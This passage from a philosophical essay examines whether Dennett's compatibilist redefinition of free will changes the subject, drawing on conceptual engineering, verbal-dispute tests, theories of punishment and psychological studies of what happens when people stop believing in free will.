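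Harris accepts some corrections to concepts. He agrees, for example, that scientists have changed the concept of memory and are still studying memory. So he needs a way to tell whether a new definition corrects a concept or changes the subject, and Dennett needs one to answer him.

### Carnap's explication and Strawson's objection

Philosophers had a similar argument about the work of Rudolf Carnap, a logician and philosopher of science. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Carnap recommended explication, his term for replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one that is more useful for some purpose. One of his examples replaces the everyday ideas of warm and cold with temperature. A room may feel warm to someone coming in from the snow and cool to someone leaving a sauna, but both will read the same temperature on a thermometer.

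P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that explication doesn't solve typical philosophical problems, because someone puzzled by an everyday concept wants to understand that concept. Offering her a scientific replacement, he wrote, is "to do something utterly irrelevant" (quoted in Kocurek, *What Topic Continuity Problem?*). The objection seems stronger for free will than for warmth. A person who wonders whether she could have acted differently wants to know whether something she believes about herself is true, rather than to be given a more precise concept.

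Strawson compared philosophers to grammarians, who describe rules that speakers already follow without being able to state them. Koch (2021), in *Why Conceptual Engineers Should Not Worry About Topics*, points out that on this view any replacement of a concept is irrelevant, however small the change. More recent philosophers accept that people may revise concepts but worry that they can go too far, and want to know where the limit is. Harris's complaint is of this newer kind, since he allows revision of the concept of memory.

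The newer worry belongs to conceptual engineering, a field whose practitioners assess concepts and try to improve them. *Introduction to the special issue New Thoughts on Conceptual Engineering* (De Donato-Rodríguez, 2025) describes the field's rapid growth since 2018. Amie Thomasson, one of its leading figures, lists freedom and responsibility among the concepts that matter greatly in human life but don't belong to any science. If she is right, Dennett's comparisons with astronomy and the psychology of memory give his argument only limited support, because no group of experts has the authority to correct "free will" for everyone.

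### How a "yes" can answer another question

*Downplaying the change of subject objection to conceptual engineering* (Belleri, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary philosopher, Erika, who asks whether free will is compatible with determinism. In Erika's language, "free will" means the capacity to do otherwise. During her research she decides that "being the sole source of one's actions" fits people's judgments about cases better, so she adopts it as the new meaning and announces that free will is compatible with determinism. A critic can reply that she asked about the capacity to do otherwise but answered a question about something else.

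Erika's answer is surprising, since determinism seems to threaten being the *sole* source of an action at least as much as it threatens the capacity to do otherwise. But the critic's point would hold even if her answer were obviously correct, and it also applies to Dennett. Free will is incompatible with determinism by definition if the term means the libertarian power, but a determined person can have free will if it means the ability to respond to reasons. So someone who denies that a determined person can have free will in the first sense doesn't contradict someone who says they can have it in the second.

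Belleri thinks that Erika can admit to changing the subject and still claim to have continued her inquiry. Some inquiries are open to new meanings from the start, while others are not. A child who asks whether fish lay eggs wants to know about fish as people now understand the word. Astronomers, however, kept finding objects like Pluto, including Eris, until they could no longer call Pluto a planet without counting dozens of others as planets too. When they met in 2006 to decide what a planet is, nobody expected them to answer by consulting the old definition. They were still continuing the same inquiry because they aimed to answer the question they had started with. Belleri advises philosophers to say which kind of inquiry they are conducting, and to mention any change of meaning when they give their answer.

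This helps Dennett, who says openly that he is offering people a better concept. It helps him less with readers who, like the child who comes to the adult, want to know whether they have the power they have always assumed they had. They need to hear first that they don't. Belleri also recognises that inquiry can show that some questions no longer make sense. Once chemists had concluded that there was no phlogiston, nobody could sensibly ask whether it was toxic. Harris thinks the same is true of "Do we have free will?", and openness to revision doesn't show that he is wrong.

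*The Old Problem Problem* (2026) raises the further difficulty that a philosopher might keep to the subject and still leave the original problem unsolved, and offers a reply on behalf of conceptual engineers. Dennett has a fairly simple reply, because he does answer the original question. He says that the libertarian power is incoherent and that nobody has it, and then argues that nobody needs it. The charge that he avoids the old problem is fair only where he says "we have free will" without also denying that anyone has the libertarian power.

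### Tests of continuity

Herman Cappelen, whose book *Fixing Language* (2018) did much to establish conceptual engineering as a field, proposes to judge whether speakers are talking about the same topic by how people report what they say. Suppose one speaker calls Serena strong for a tennis player and another calls her strong for a celebrity. They mean different things by "strong", but we can still report that they both said Serena is strong, so on Cappelen's view they were talking about the same topic. By this test, someone who revises a word's meaning keeps to the topic if people can use the word in its new sense to report what others said with it in the old sense.

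Dennett seems to pass Cappelen's test, since a journalist could report that Kane and Dennett both say people have free will. This report would be fair in an article about how many philosophers believe in free will, but it would badly mislead readers in one about whether free choices must be undetermined. Belleri shows that such reports are unstable in general. Suppose that the United Nations and the US Justice Department both state that a prisoner was tortured, but the UN defines torture as inflicting severe suffering for certain purposes, while the department requires pain as severe as that of, say, organ failure. A journalist can truthfully report either that they said the same thing or that they didn't. Cappelen accepts that people may dispute whether two speakers are discussing the same topic. But Dennett and Harris are disputing exactly that, so his test is a poor way to decide between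 them.

Other philosophers look at what a concept is for. Sally Haslanger argues that "family" now covers more kinds of household than it used to, but its function is still to keep track of how people organise domestic life, including raising children and handing down property. Belleri replies that one could describe the earlier function more narrowly, as keeping track of domestic life *organised around heterosexual marriage*. On that description the function has changed, and she doubts that any evidence could show which description is correct.

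The same thing happens with free will. Dennett's version serves the concept's function if that function is to pick out the people whom others may hold responsible, but not if it is to pick out those who deserve to suffer for what they did, even when their suffering helps nobody. Dennett claims that his kind of free will can play all the *valuable* roles that people have traditionally given to free will. The word "valuable" lets him leave out any role he disapproves of. He may be right to disapprove, and Koch argues that reformers should sometimes abandon a concept's original function. But Dennett can't then cite the fact that the function is the same as independent evidence that he hasn't changed the subject.

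Kocurek makes the function test more useful by separating a concept from the role it fills. Replacing the concept doesn't always change the topic, because the topic may be how best to fill the role. Dennett stays on topic if people are asking what kind of control makes someone responsible, since he is proposing a new concept for an old role. His description of self-control is off topic if they are asking whether anyone can choose otherwise with the past and the laws of nature held fixed. Both questions are old, and people have used "Do we have free will?" to ask each of them.

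Frank Jackson offers a third test in *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998). He thinks compatibilist arguments show that determinism is compatible with a certain conception of free action, but not with free action "as understood by the folk". This conception is near enough to the folk's to count as a natural extension of it, and it does the same theoretical job in settling questions of responsibility and punishment.

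Dennett's concept keeps most of the original but gives up the claim about exactly the same conditions. Whether it is still "near enough" depends on how much weight one gives that claim, which Jackson's phrase doesn't specify. In *Response to Daniel Dennett on Free Will Skepticism* (2017), Pereboom objects that by Jackson's and Dennett's standards, nearly everyone in the debate is a compatibilist, including himself and probably Harris. That would make it hard to explain the hard determinists in the survey Dennett cites. After 25 years in the field, Pereboom couldn't think of one clear example of a philosopher who would still count as denying free will.

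A defender of Jackson could answer that Pereboom fails the second half of the test. Pereboom thinks that no concept compatible with determinism can identify people who deserve punishment, but that many such concepts can be used to decide whom to detain, deter or reason with. So Jackson's test, like the function test, gives different results depending on whether desert is part of the theoretical job.

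In *Topic Continuity in Conceptual Engineering and Beyond* (2021; in print 2024), McPherson and Plunkett give up the search for a single test of whether a new definition changes the subject. They distinguish continuity in communication, in what a term represents and in the inferences people draw with it. They think each comes in degrees and that its importance depends on the interests of the people in the conversation.

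On this account, Dennett's definition works well when the notary asks whether he is signing of his own free will. They understand each other, and the notary can still infer from "yes" that nobody has threatened him. The definition works less well with someone who reasons that a murderer acted of his own free will and so could have held back with his brain in exactly the same state. She would have to give up that inference, and until she learned what Dennett meant, she might think he endorsed it. McPherson and Plunkett would allow the notary to say that Dennett has kept to the topic and the other person to say that he hasn't. This describes the situation well, but it won't satisfy Dennett or Harris, because each thinks the other has the wrong interests.

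### Is a revised concept still about responsibility?

Vargas also faces the charge of changing the subject, in the form McCormick calls the reference-anchoring problem. McCormick distinguishes two possibilities, that a revisionist is no longer talking about responsibility and that he is talking about something people never cared about.

Michael McKenna doubts that responsibility has any nature beyond our concept of it. Chemists could revise the concept of water because water has a nature they could discover, whatever anyone thought about it. If responsibility has no such nature, a revised concept can't describe it more accurately, and a philosopher who changes the concept has only changed the subject. McCormick mentions that mathematicians revised the concept of continuity for purely theoretical reasons, without discovering a substance. But she admits that it isn't obvious what the corresponding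 reasons would be for responsibility.

Pereboom grants that people could revise their conception of responsibility and keep the same concept. He asks whether Vargas's version is, in Jackson's phrase, "near enough" to the ordinary one. If it isn't, Vargas is using one word for two concepts, which invites confusion.

McCormick replies that Vargas's method already ties his account to the ordinary concept. Vargas begins with the function the concept serves for people, and his critics identify responsibility by the same function. McCormick claims only that he and his critics are therefore talking about the same thing. This doesn't guarantee that he is describing real responsibility, since they could all be mistaken about what it is.

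This is a good answer to McKenna, because it doesn't require responsibility to have a hidden nature. It is less successful against Pereboom. As McCormick acknowledges in a note, an account that starts from the concept's role may not preserve that role. She also describes the role as regulating judgments about when people *deserve* praise and blame. Vargas gives up basic desert, so Pereboom can say that the role has changed.

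Vargas distinguishes connotational revision, in which people give up beliefs that never helped to fix what "responsibility" refers to, from denotational revision, in which they give up something that did. If his own proposal turns out to be denotational, he will have changed what the word refers to and will be describing a nearby property, which McCormick writes as "responsibility*". Vargas thinks the change would still be warranted as long as the nearby property organises our beliefs and practices in familiar ways, counts in deliberation just as the old one did, and has the same moral significance. Tom could still use an account of responsibility* to decide how to treat Maya. McCormick adds that the critic would then have to explain why anyone should care about the original property instead.

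Pereboom can meet that challenge if the two properties differ in moral significance. Suppose being responsible would make it good for Maya to suffer for her broken promise, while being responsible* would only make it appropriate for Tom to blame her under rules that improve people over time. Anyone deciding how to treat her would want to know which she was. The fallback therefore works only if responsibility* justifies everything worth keeping in how we now treat wrongdoers. If it does, it hardly matters whether we call Vargas a revisionist or, as McCormick suggests in a note, a "replacementist".

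### Does continuity matter?

Koch thinks that conceptual engineers should stop worrying about continuity. He separates three questions that people treat as one when they ask whether a revision goes too far: whether the new concept is worth having, whether it is an altered form of the old concept or a different one, and whether to keep the old word for it.

Koch argues that the answer to the second question has no bearing on the first. In his thought experiment, Andy and David persuade their community to count information stored in a notebook or phone among a person's beliefs. Susan then proves to everybody's satisfaction that they have replaced the concept of belief rather than revised it. Koch sees no reason for Andy and David to withdraw their proposal, because if it was useful before Susan's discovery, it is just as useful afterwards.

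Koch argues that whether to keep the old word depends on the likely effects. He discusses the philosopher Kate Manne, who uses "misogyny" for the social forces that police women's behaviour, whereas most people use it for some men's hatred of women. Keeping the word may cause misunderstandings, but it also conveys that these forces are what people should have been worrying about, and it carries over the strong feelings the word already arouses.

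Dennett can defend keeping the term "free will" in the same way, because it encourages people to care about the control they have over their lives. Harris objects to keeping it because he thinks it also preserves the feeling that evildoers are the ultimate source of their evil. Koch's approach turns this dispute into a practical question about which effect is stronger, which seems better than arguing about whether the old and new concepts are the same.

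But staying on the same subject still matters when someone claims to refute another person's view. Manne could be right about social forces without having shown that many men hate women. Dennett's concept may be worth having, but he can't use it to show that Harris is wrong to say "free will is an illusion", because Harris uses the term for something else.

Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp also try to get around Strawson's objection, by treating conceptual engineering as innovation rather than the repair of defective concepts. An innovation succeeds when people go on using the new concept because it does what its designers intended. According to De Donato-Rodríguez, Otávio Bueno replied to them in 2025 that talk of functions is uninformative unless someone explains how a concept comes to succeed. Bueno looks instead at how people refine concepts in response to counterexamples. Compatibilists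 have done this with free will, adding a capacity to respond to reasons because of cases like Luke's agoraphobia. On this view, Dennett's concept refines an older philosophical one, whether or not it also repairs the popular one.

### The dispute without the term

A dispute is merely verbal if the two sides appear to disagree only because they use a word differently. In "Verbal Disputes" (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes a test he calls the method of elimination. The two sides stop using the disputed word and look for a sentence that they still disagree about and that expresses part of their original dispute. If they can't find one, the dispute was probably verbal. If they can, they should argue about that sentence. It often helps to give each meaning of the disputed word its own label.

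Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, recommends the same exercise, which he calls "taboo your words". His example is two people who disagree about whether a tree that falls in a deserted forest makes a sound. When they can't use the word "sound", one says that the tree causes vibrations in the air, the other says that nobody hears it, and they find that they agree.

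One part of the exchange between Dennett and Harris ends this way. Harris had written that people can take no credit for what happens to the extent that chance is involved. Dennett answered with a story about a space pirate who will destroy the world unless a woman answers three questions correctly. For each question, a quantum event determines whether she must answer by pressing buttons with her fingers or pedals with her feet. She gets all three right and deserves credit for saving the world, even though nobody could have predicted her exact movements. Harris replied that he had never meant to deny this. He meant that people could take no credit if chance produced their beliefs and opinions, and Dennett had been saying as much for decades.

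To apply the method to their main dispute, we can call the power to do otherwise in exactly the same conditions free will-1, and the general capacity to respond to reasons free will-2. Dennett and Harris both deny that anyone has free will-1. They also agree about free will-2, since Harris says they both think that being responsive to reasons is part of what makes us human.

| Statement | Dennett | Harris |
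|---|---|---|
| Somebody has free will-1 | No | No |
| Normal adults have free will-2 | Yes | Yes |
| Most people believe that they have free will-1 | Doubted it in 2014, later largely agreed | Yes |
| The main thing to tell the public is that nobody has free will-1 | No | Yes |
| Someone with free will-2 but not free will-1 can deserve blame | Yes | No |

The dispute about whether free will *exists* is therefore verbal. Dennett almost concedes this when he writes that it all comes down to "who gets to decide how to use the term". But the last three rows of the table show that he and Harris weren't arguing only about a word. The third row is a question for psychologists, and the fourth depends on what people do when they hear each message. The fifth is a moral question, and it was part of the original quarrel, since Harris complains that Dennett ignores the ordinary idea "with all its moral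 implications".

"Deserve" may need the same treatment as "free will". Dennett and Harris both reject basic desert, but Harris suspects Dennett of thinking that some people ought to be punished for reasons that have little to do with any good the punishment does. Pereboom reads Dennett in nearly the opposite way, as wanting to keep the language of desert because that has the best results. He asks whether Dennett's deserved punishments are then anything more than incentives. If they aren't, the disagreement in the fifth row is partly verbal too. Without using either word, Dennett and Harris can still disagree about whether Tom's resentment of Maya is justified or is only a natural reaction that he should try to get over.

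### "A compatibilist in everything but name"

Dennett calls Harris "a compatibilist in everything but name" because, he says, Harris already accepts compatibilism about moral responsibility and about the difference between voluntary and involuntary acts. According to Dennett, Harris rejects it only for free will, because he insists on giving that term the incoherent meaning it has for people who haven't thought about it carefully.

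Harris replies that Dennett can't really believe this, because Dennett sometimes accuses him of throwing the baby out with the bathwater and at other times only of refusing to call the baby by its right name. Harris fairly asks which it is. If they disagree only about a name, Harris hasn't thrown out anything Dennett wants to keep, and Dennett should find far fewer errors in Harris's book than his phrase "museum of mistakes" suggests.

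The remark is accurate about human abilities. Harris accepts that normal people respond to incentives and punishments in a way that people with impaired self-control don't. If accepting this makes someone a compatibilist, Harris and Pereboom both are, and the label no longer distinguishes Dennett from the people he is arguing with. But Harris isn't a compatibilist if the term also requires believing that people whose actions are determined can deserve blame. He rejects the conventional notion of blame, and says that Dennett's compatibilism looks like an attempt to justify it.

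One could also reverse Dennett's remark and call him a hard determinist in everything but name. The philosopher Stephen Morris, whom Pereboom quotes, argues that Dennett has defined "free will" and "moral responsibility" in a way that removes any substantive difference between his position and hard determinism. Morris's argument has the same weakness as Dennett's remark, since a hard determinist would not normally say, as Dennett does, that free will of the right kind "justifies both praise and blame, reward and punishment".

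## What each choice does to blame, punishment and behaviour

In a note to his review of Harris's book, Dennett warns that if nobody is really responsible, no contract is valid, and we should empty the prisons and abolish mortgages. Harris replies that he is no more inclined than Dennett to release dangerous criminals. His view doesn't cancel Maya's debt to Tom either, since a society can enforce loans solely because lending does good. But he and Dennett disagree about what justifies punishment, and each thinks the other's message to the public is harmful.

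### Hatred and the reasons to punish

Harris argues that people's feelings about a wrongdoer change when they learn what made him act as he did. If doctors find that a tumour caused a man's violence, most of us stop blaming him. Harris thinks that a complete understanding of a normal brain would excuse its owner in the same way. His other example is the serial killer Jeffrey Dahmer, whose genes and experiences were already leading him towards murder when he was six. We could reasonably feel compassion for the boy, and Harris thinks we could feel it for the man too. He considers hating the man natural but irrational, but he thinks that understanding the causes of people's behaviour doesn't undermine love.

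On this view, the only reason to hold people responsible is that doing so has useful effects, such as deterring crime, reforming offenders and keeping dangerous people off the streets. Harris calls punishment "an extraordinarily blunt instrument" that we need because we understand so little about the brain. He thinks that if scientists really understood why people behave as they do, perhaps two hundred years from now, our present punishments would make neither practical nor moral sense.

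Coyne draws the same conclusion for criminal law, and complains that Dennett wrongly describes incompatibilists as opposed to punishment. He would punish to rehabilitate offenders, protect the public and deter others, but never for retribution. He rejects the death penalty because it assumes that the criminal had a choice, because it doesn't deter anyone, and because courts can't undo it after a mistake. The last two reasons matter more than he suggests, since determinism counts against execution only as retribution. A determinist who believed that executions saved lives would need some other reason to oppose them.

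Dennett doubts the comparison with the tumour. He thinks a tumour excuses someone if it damages his ability to recognise reasons and act on them, and a full description of a healthy brain would reveal causes but no such damage. Harris thinks a full explanation excuses someone even if it reveals no damage. His example of Dahmer doesn't settle this, because people can pity a man for what he became and still blame him for what he did. The example is more persuasive as an argument against hatred. Someone who hates a murderer usually wants him to suffer even if this helps nobody, and Dennett, who calls basic desert indefensible, has no reason to defend that wish.

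Dennett worries more about what would replace punishment. He asks whether we want to treat all lawbreakers as patients and give them "indefinitely large amounts of involuntary 'therapy'" in asylums. The idea of desert can also protect offenders, since a shoplifter who deserves a month in jail doesn't deserve ten years, even if ten years would deter others. Harris and Coyne need some other limit on what the state may do to people for the sake of good effects. Harris doesn't give one when he says we may lock up incorrigibly dangerous people for ever.

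### Penalties in sport

Dennett agrees with Harris that much of what people call justice is a desire for retaliation, and he calls the American prison system barbaric. But he thinks no society could manage without punishment. He compares it to penalties in football, where a referee warns players with a yellow card and sends them off with a red one. The referee doesn't ask whether a player who commits a foul had a bad upbringing. Dennett thinks the rules are fair to everyone who can follow them, and that without strict enforcement the game would not be worth playing.

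Dennett adds that good consequences can justify even the parts of the law that seem retributive, such as the requirement of *mens rea*, a guilty mind. This is plausible, because if courts punished drivers as severely for unavoidable accidents as for deliberate attacks, everyone would fear the law more and nobody would be safer from accidents. Similarly, people can have good practical reasons for a rule that bases punishment only on what the offender did.

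The comparison with football shows that a penalty can be fair even if the player didn't create his own character. It is less convincing when applied to prison. Footballers choose to play, while a prisoner never chose the rules he is punished under. A player who gets a red card misses the rest of the match, but a prisoner may lose years of his life. Dennett says we have tacitly agreed to our society's terms, but it is hard to say this of someone who has benefited little from them.

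In 2014 Dennett wrote that the best rules make no allowance for differences in "heritage, training, or innate skill", and that society works the same way. But three years later he said that poverty, abuse and a lack of basic security should affect our decisions about who is blameworthy. He also endorsed a proposal by his colleague Erin Kelly that an unjust society should compensate the people it imprisons, for instance with education, health care and job opportunities. Referees don't compensate players for disadvantages in their upbringing, so Dennett's later view of punishment relies less on the comparison with sport.

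### Where Dennett and Pereboom differ in practice

Pereboom objects that a defence of this kind leaves out basic desert and turns punishments into mere incentives. Dennett replies that a system of punishment has to be morally legitimate as well as effective. He thinks people deserve a penalty in a non-basic sense when they knowingly break terms they have tacitly accepted, and he asks what basic desert would add. Pereboom doubts that it would add anything good, because it seems to imply that harming a wrongdoer is valuable in itself. But he concludes that we should stop relying on desert altogether, while Dennett wants to keep the non-basic kind.

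Pereboom replaces resentful blame with moral protest. Tom can tell Maya that she was wrong to spend his money. His aims would be to protect himself from further broken promises, repair their friendship and help her become more reliable. Even if she has already changed, he may still have reason to protest, since protesting could be a step towards reconciliation.

Pereboom accepts fines, and probably short prison terms, as deterrents to crime, provided they leave the offender able to live reasonably well. He thinks harsher penalties would use the offender merely as a means to other people's safety. Harris and Coyne need this kind of limit. Mild penalties won't deter some dangerous offenders, whom Pereboom compares to carriers of a serious infectious disease. We may quarantine a carrier even if he isn't to blame for being ill, but we may do him no more harm than safety requires, and we ought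 to try to cure him. Likewise, the state may detain a dangerous criminal but has to try to rehabilitate him.

Dennett sees "a clear path to consensus" in which everyone gives up retribution and supports a much more humane system of punishment. He and Pereboom would still disagree about some cases. Suppose a man kills his business partner for money and is then paralysed in an accident, so he is no longer a danger to anyone. The quarantine model gives no reason to detain him for long, although Pereboom might allow a short sentence to deter others. Dennett can say that the man knew the penalty for murder and that the state has to enforce it if people are to take the law seriously.

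Pereboom and Dennett could also disagree about someone who is dangerous but hasn't committed a crime. Health officials quarantine carriers of a disease before they infect anyone, so Pereboom's comparison with quarantine seems to allow the state to detain such a person, subject to his strong presumption against confining people. On Dennett's account, competent adults become liable to punishment only when they knowingly break a rule. This gives them a protection they would lose if the state treated them only as risks.

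### The fear of telling people

Dennett also argues that it is harmful to tell people they have no free will. *Erasmus* (Dennett, 2012), an essay he wrote on receiving the Erasmus Prize, describes an "arms race" between persuaders and the people they try to persuade. Parents pass on folk tales about innocents who fall for smooth talkers so that their children learn to be careful. If neuroscientists announce that the environment already controls us all like puppets, people may conclude there is no point in being careful. Dennett thinks this would be a mistake, because influence that works through a person's own reasoning is not manipulation.

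Dennett repeated the warning in stronger terms in a video for the website Big Think, where he called neuroscientists who deny free will in public "mischievous" and "irresponsible", according to Why Evolution Is True's *Dennett tries to save free will, fails* (2015). Why Evolution Is True's *Dan Dennett and Sean Carroll on illusions, consciousness, free will* (2020) reports that he and Carroll seemed to regard such denials as "anti-social behavior".

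Coyne calls Dennett's warning a "Little People's argument", like that of an atheist who thinks ordinary people should keep believing in God. In *Does eroding belief in free will cause cheating?* (Why Evolution Is True, 2013), he compares it to the creationist argument that belief in evolution makes people behave like beasts. Coyne suspects that such fears motivate compatibilism, but he acknowledges in the same post that compatibilism is older than any psychological evidence about the effects of denying free will. Dennett denied making a Little People's argument, and he did think the denial of free will was false as well as harmful.

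Coyne's description fits the philosopher Saul Smilansky much better. Smilansky agrees that people lack libertarian free will, but thinks the illusion of having it is mostly beneficial and we should leave it alone. Genschow, Cracco and colleagues (2022) summarise his view in *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences*, writing that he thinks undermining the belief would weaken the basis of moral behaviour, with catastrophic results. Coyne objects that rational people can't make themselves believe something because it would be good for them. That is true of people who have already lost the belief, but Smilansky can still advise them not to talk others out of it. Coyne's better objection is that hiding the truth from the public is condescending.

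Harris says that Dennett's concerns about law and order "have nothing to do with the philosophical or scientific merits of the case". He is right that they don't affect whether anyone has a libertarian power of choice, but whether to keep the term "free will" depends on the effects of keeping it. Harris himself appeals to effects when he argues that "helping to close the door on human hatred" would do more good than "tinkering with a popular illusion".

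### Does losing the belief make people behave worse?

The best-known evidence for Dennett's fear is a 2008 paper by the psychologists Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler. In their first experiment, 30 undergraduates read one of two passages by the biologist Francis Crick. One argued that free will is an illusion, and the other didn't mention free will. The students then did arithmetic on a computer that showed them the answers, supposedly because of a fault, unless they stopped it. Those who had read the passage against free will cheated more, averaging 14.0 on the measure of cheating, compared with 9.7 for the others. In the second experiment, participants who had read deterministic statements overpaid themselves for their performance on a test, while those who had read statements in favour of free will did not.

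The psychologist Rolf Zwaan and his students repeated the first experiment online with about 150 Americans. According to *Why Evolution Is True*, those who had read the passage against free will cheated slightly less than the others (4.5 compared with 6.0), a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Zwaan suspected that the original result was a false positive. But the passage didn't weaken people's belief in free will in his study, so the study couldn't show what happens when that belief weakens. The samples also differed, as the original students were at the University of Utah and about half were active Mormons, whose church attaches great importance to free will.

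Genschow and colleagues, including Schooler, combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. They measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's scores normally vary. Texts, statements and videos against free will reduced belief in it by 0.29 standard deviations and increased belief in determinism by 0.17. Both effects are small. The table gives the effects on behaviour and attitudes. A positive number means more of the outcome among people who received the message against free will.

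| Outcome | Experiments | Average effect | 95% confidence interval | After correction for small-study bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antisocial behaviour | 23 | 0.33 | 0.11 to 0.55 | 0 |
| Cheating | 8 | 0.39 | −0.12 to 0.91 | 0 |
| Conformity | 6 | 0.26 | −0.16 to 0.68 | 0 |
| Punishment | 9 | −0.15 | −0.36 to 0.07 | 0 |

The correction makes a large difference because the effects came mainly from small experiments. A small experiment can reach statistical significance only if it finds a large effect, and journals are more likely to publish significant results. The average effect on antisocial behaviour was 0.50 in published experiments but 0.15 in unpublished ones. For cheating, conformity and punishment, the corrected figures are uncertain because there were so few experiments.

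For antisocial behaviour, the experiments that changed people's belief in free will found no larger effect than the rest. This is evidence against attributing the null results to experiments that, like Zwaan's, failed to change the belief. *Are post-error adjustments influenced by beliefs in free will?* describes an attempt to repeat an experiment in which people who had read Crick's passage slowed down less than usual after making a mistake. The passage weakened belief in free will about as much as in the original study, but this time it did not affect how people performed.

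Coyne welcomed the combined analysis in Why Evolution Is True's *A meta-analysis of many studies shows no long-term consequences* (2022). That title overstates the result, because Genschow and colleagues found that the change in belief in free will was already weaker by the end of the experimental session. The studies therefore provide little evidence about people who lose the belief for good, and the researchers leave open whether hearing the message repeatedly would affect behaviour. Coyne hopes that giving up the belief makes people more empathetic and less retributive, but the experiments provide no better evidence for that benefit than for the harm Dennett fears.

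The experiments also don't test the fear Dennett described in *Erasmus*, that people will stop guarding against manipulation. Conformity is the closest outcome in the table, but someone can agree with a group without having been manipulated. The experiments don't test exactly what Harris tells people either. The passage from Crick says that our choices have "already been predetermined for us and we cannot change that", which sounds like fate, whereas Harris insists that people can change and that their efforts matter. Messages against free will slightly increased belief in fate, by 0.13 standard deviations, so any effect on behaviour might come from fatalism.

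The messages also reduced belief in a mind separate from the body, by about as much as they reduced belief in free will. *It Is Belief in Dualism, and Not Free Will*, which follows up an earlier study of helping, found that this belief predicted helping best. If people became less helpful because they stopped believing in a separate mind, Dennett's corrected concept would reduce helping as much as Harris's denial, since both men reject such a mind.

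### Belief in free will and harsh punishment

Harris and Coyne argue that the ordinary belief in free will supports cruel punishment. Surveys consistently find that people who believe more strongly in free will tend to favour harsher punishment. *Free will belief predicts everyday punitiveness across 44 countries* extends this finding from crime to everyday life. It explains that people who think a wrongdoer chose freely hold him more responsible, and so think he deserves to suffer even if nobody benefits.

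*Meditation, free-will beliefs, and sentencing attitudes* reports a recent survey of people in Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom. In the combined sample, people who believed more strongly in free will favoured harsher punishment. But both belief and severity also varied by country. If people in one country believed more in free will and, for an unrelated reason, also favoured longer sentences, the combined figures would show a connection even if belief had no effect on views on punishment.

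Even a connection within each country would not show that believing in free will makes people want to punish severely. People who already want to punish severely may find it convenient to believe that offenders choose freely, or a conservative or religious outlook may encourage both. The experiments can better separate cause from effect, and on average they found only a small reduction in punishment, which could be due to chance. Genschow and colleagues also cite a 2020 study in which a text against free will weakened professional judges' belief in it but didn't change their judgments. So the surveys support Harris and Coyne's suspicion that the old belief and retribution are linked, but they don't show that removing the belief would make people more merciful.

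Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) argue in *Not the free will worth looking for* that when people judge an immoral act, they consider whether that person was capable of choosing, and don't rely on a general belief about free will. If so, someone can accept that free will is an illusion and still blame Maya because she plainly could have decided to pay. This supports Dennett's view that ordinary blame depends on competence, but it also suggests that he has less to fear from Harris's book than he thought.

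### Does the law rely on the contested concept?

Harris thinks a false idea of the self affects the criminal justice system as well as people's moral intuitions. In reply, Dennett refers him to Stephen Morse, an expert on criminal law and psychiatry who wrote the 2007 article "The Non-Problem of Free Will in Forensic Psychiatry and Psychology". Morse argues that legal tests of responsibility don't mention a power to escape prior causes. A court asks whether the defendant acted intentionally, whether he could think rationally and whether anybody forced him. If having causes were an excuse, determinism would excuse everyone, but the law excuses only some people, such as young children and those with severe mental illness.

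If Morse is right, judges could accept determinism and still distinguish the guilty from the innocent just as they do now. That answers Dennett's worry about empty prisons and Harris's claim about the law. It doesn't settle why the state may punish the guilty, or how much. *Exploring Free Will Beliefs and Attitudes Towards Punishment* points out that people often justify punishment by saying the offender could have acted otherwise. A legislator who defends long sentences this way may mean a libertarian power to act otherwise, even if no statute mentions one.

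The disputed belief is therefore more likely to affect sentencing than verdicts. A court that gave up retribution could still convict the husband in Bloom's example who hit his wife on purpose and acquit the one who was asleep. But it would need to show that each year of the guilty man's sentence protected or deterred someone, or helped to reform him. Coyne and Pereboom want courts to justify sentences in roughly this way. Dennett could accept most of this approach, although he would also count the value of enforcing fair rules consistently.

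### How each message can be misunderstood

A juror who hears that Dennett believes in free will may think he means the libertarian power, and conclude that a murderer deserves to suffer for not using it. Dennett has rejected this conclusion in print, but people can easily repeat that a famous philosopher believes in free will and leave out his caveats. The misunderstanding would help preserve the harsh punishments he wants to reform.

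Readers can misunderstand Harris's message in other ways. People who ask why he bothers to write books seem to think he means that arguments and efforts make no difference. He and Dennett have both warned against confusing determinism with fatalism, but a short statement that free will is an illusion does nothing to prevent that confusion.

People may also conclude that there is no important difference between a competent adult and someone who can't control himself. Dennett accuses Harris of saying this, unfairly, since Harris accepts the difference. But Harris's comparison with the tumour can give that impression, as can Coyne's description of offenders as people with "broken brains". Readers who took these remarks literally would think that every criminal is ill. They might become more compassionate, but also more willing to approve of indefinite treatment. And a victim may hear that the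 person who hurt her couldn't help it, as McCormick's example of the tribunal illustrates.

Roskies argues in *Neuroscientific challenges to free will and responsibility* that neuroscience is not in a position to undermine our intuitive idea of freedom, and that worries about its effect on responsibility are misplaced even if people misinterpret it. The experiments on cheating and punishment give some support to the second claim, at least for brief messages. They can't show which misunderstanding is worse, because they compared messages against free will with neutral messages or messages in favour of it. To test the choice between Dennett and Harris, researchers would have to tell one group that free will is real but isn't what they think, and another that it is an illusion but people can still control themselves. They could then ask both groups to sentence the man who attacked his wife on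 purpose and the man who was asleep.
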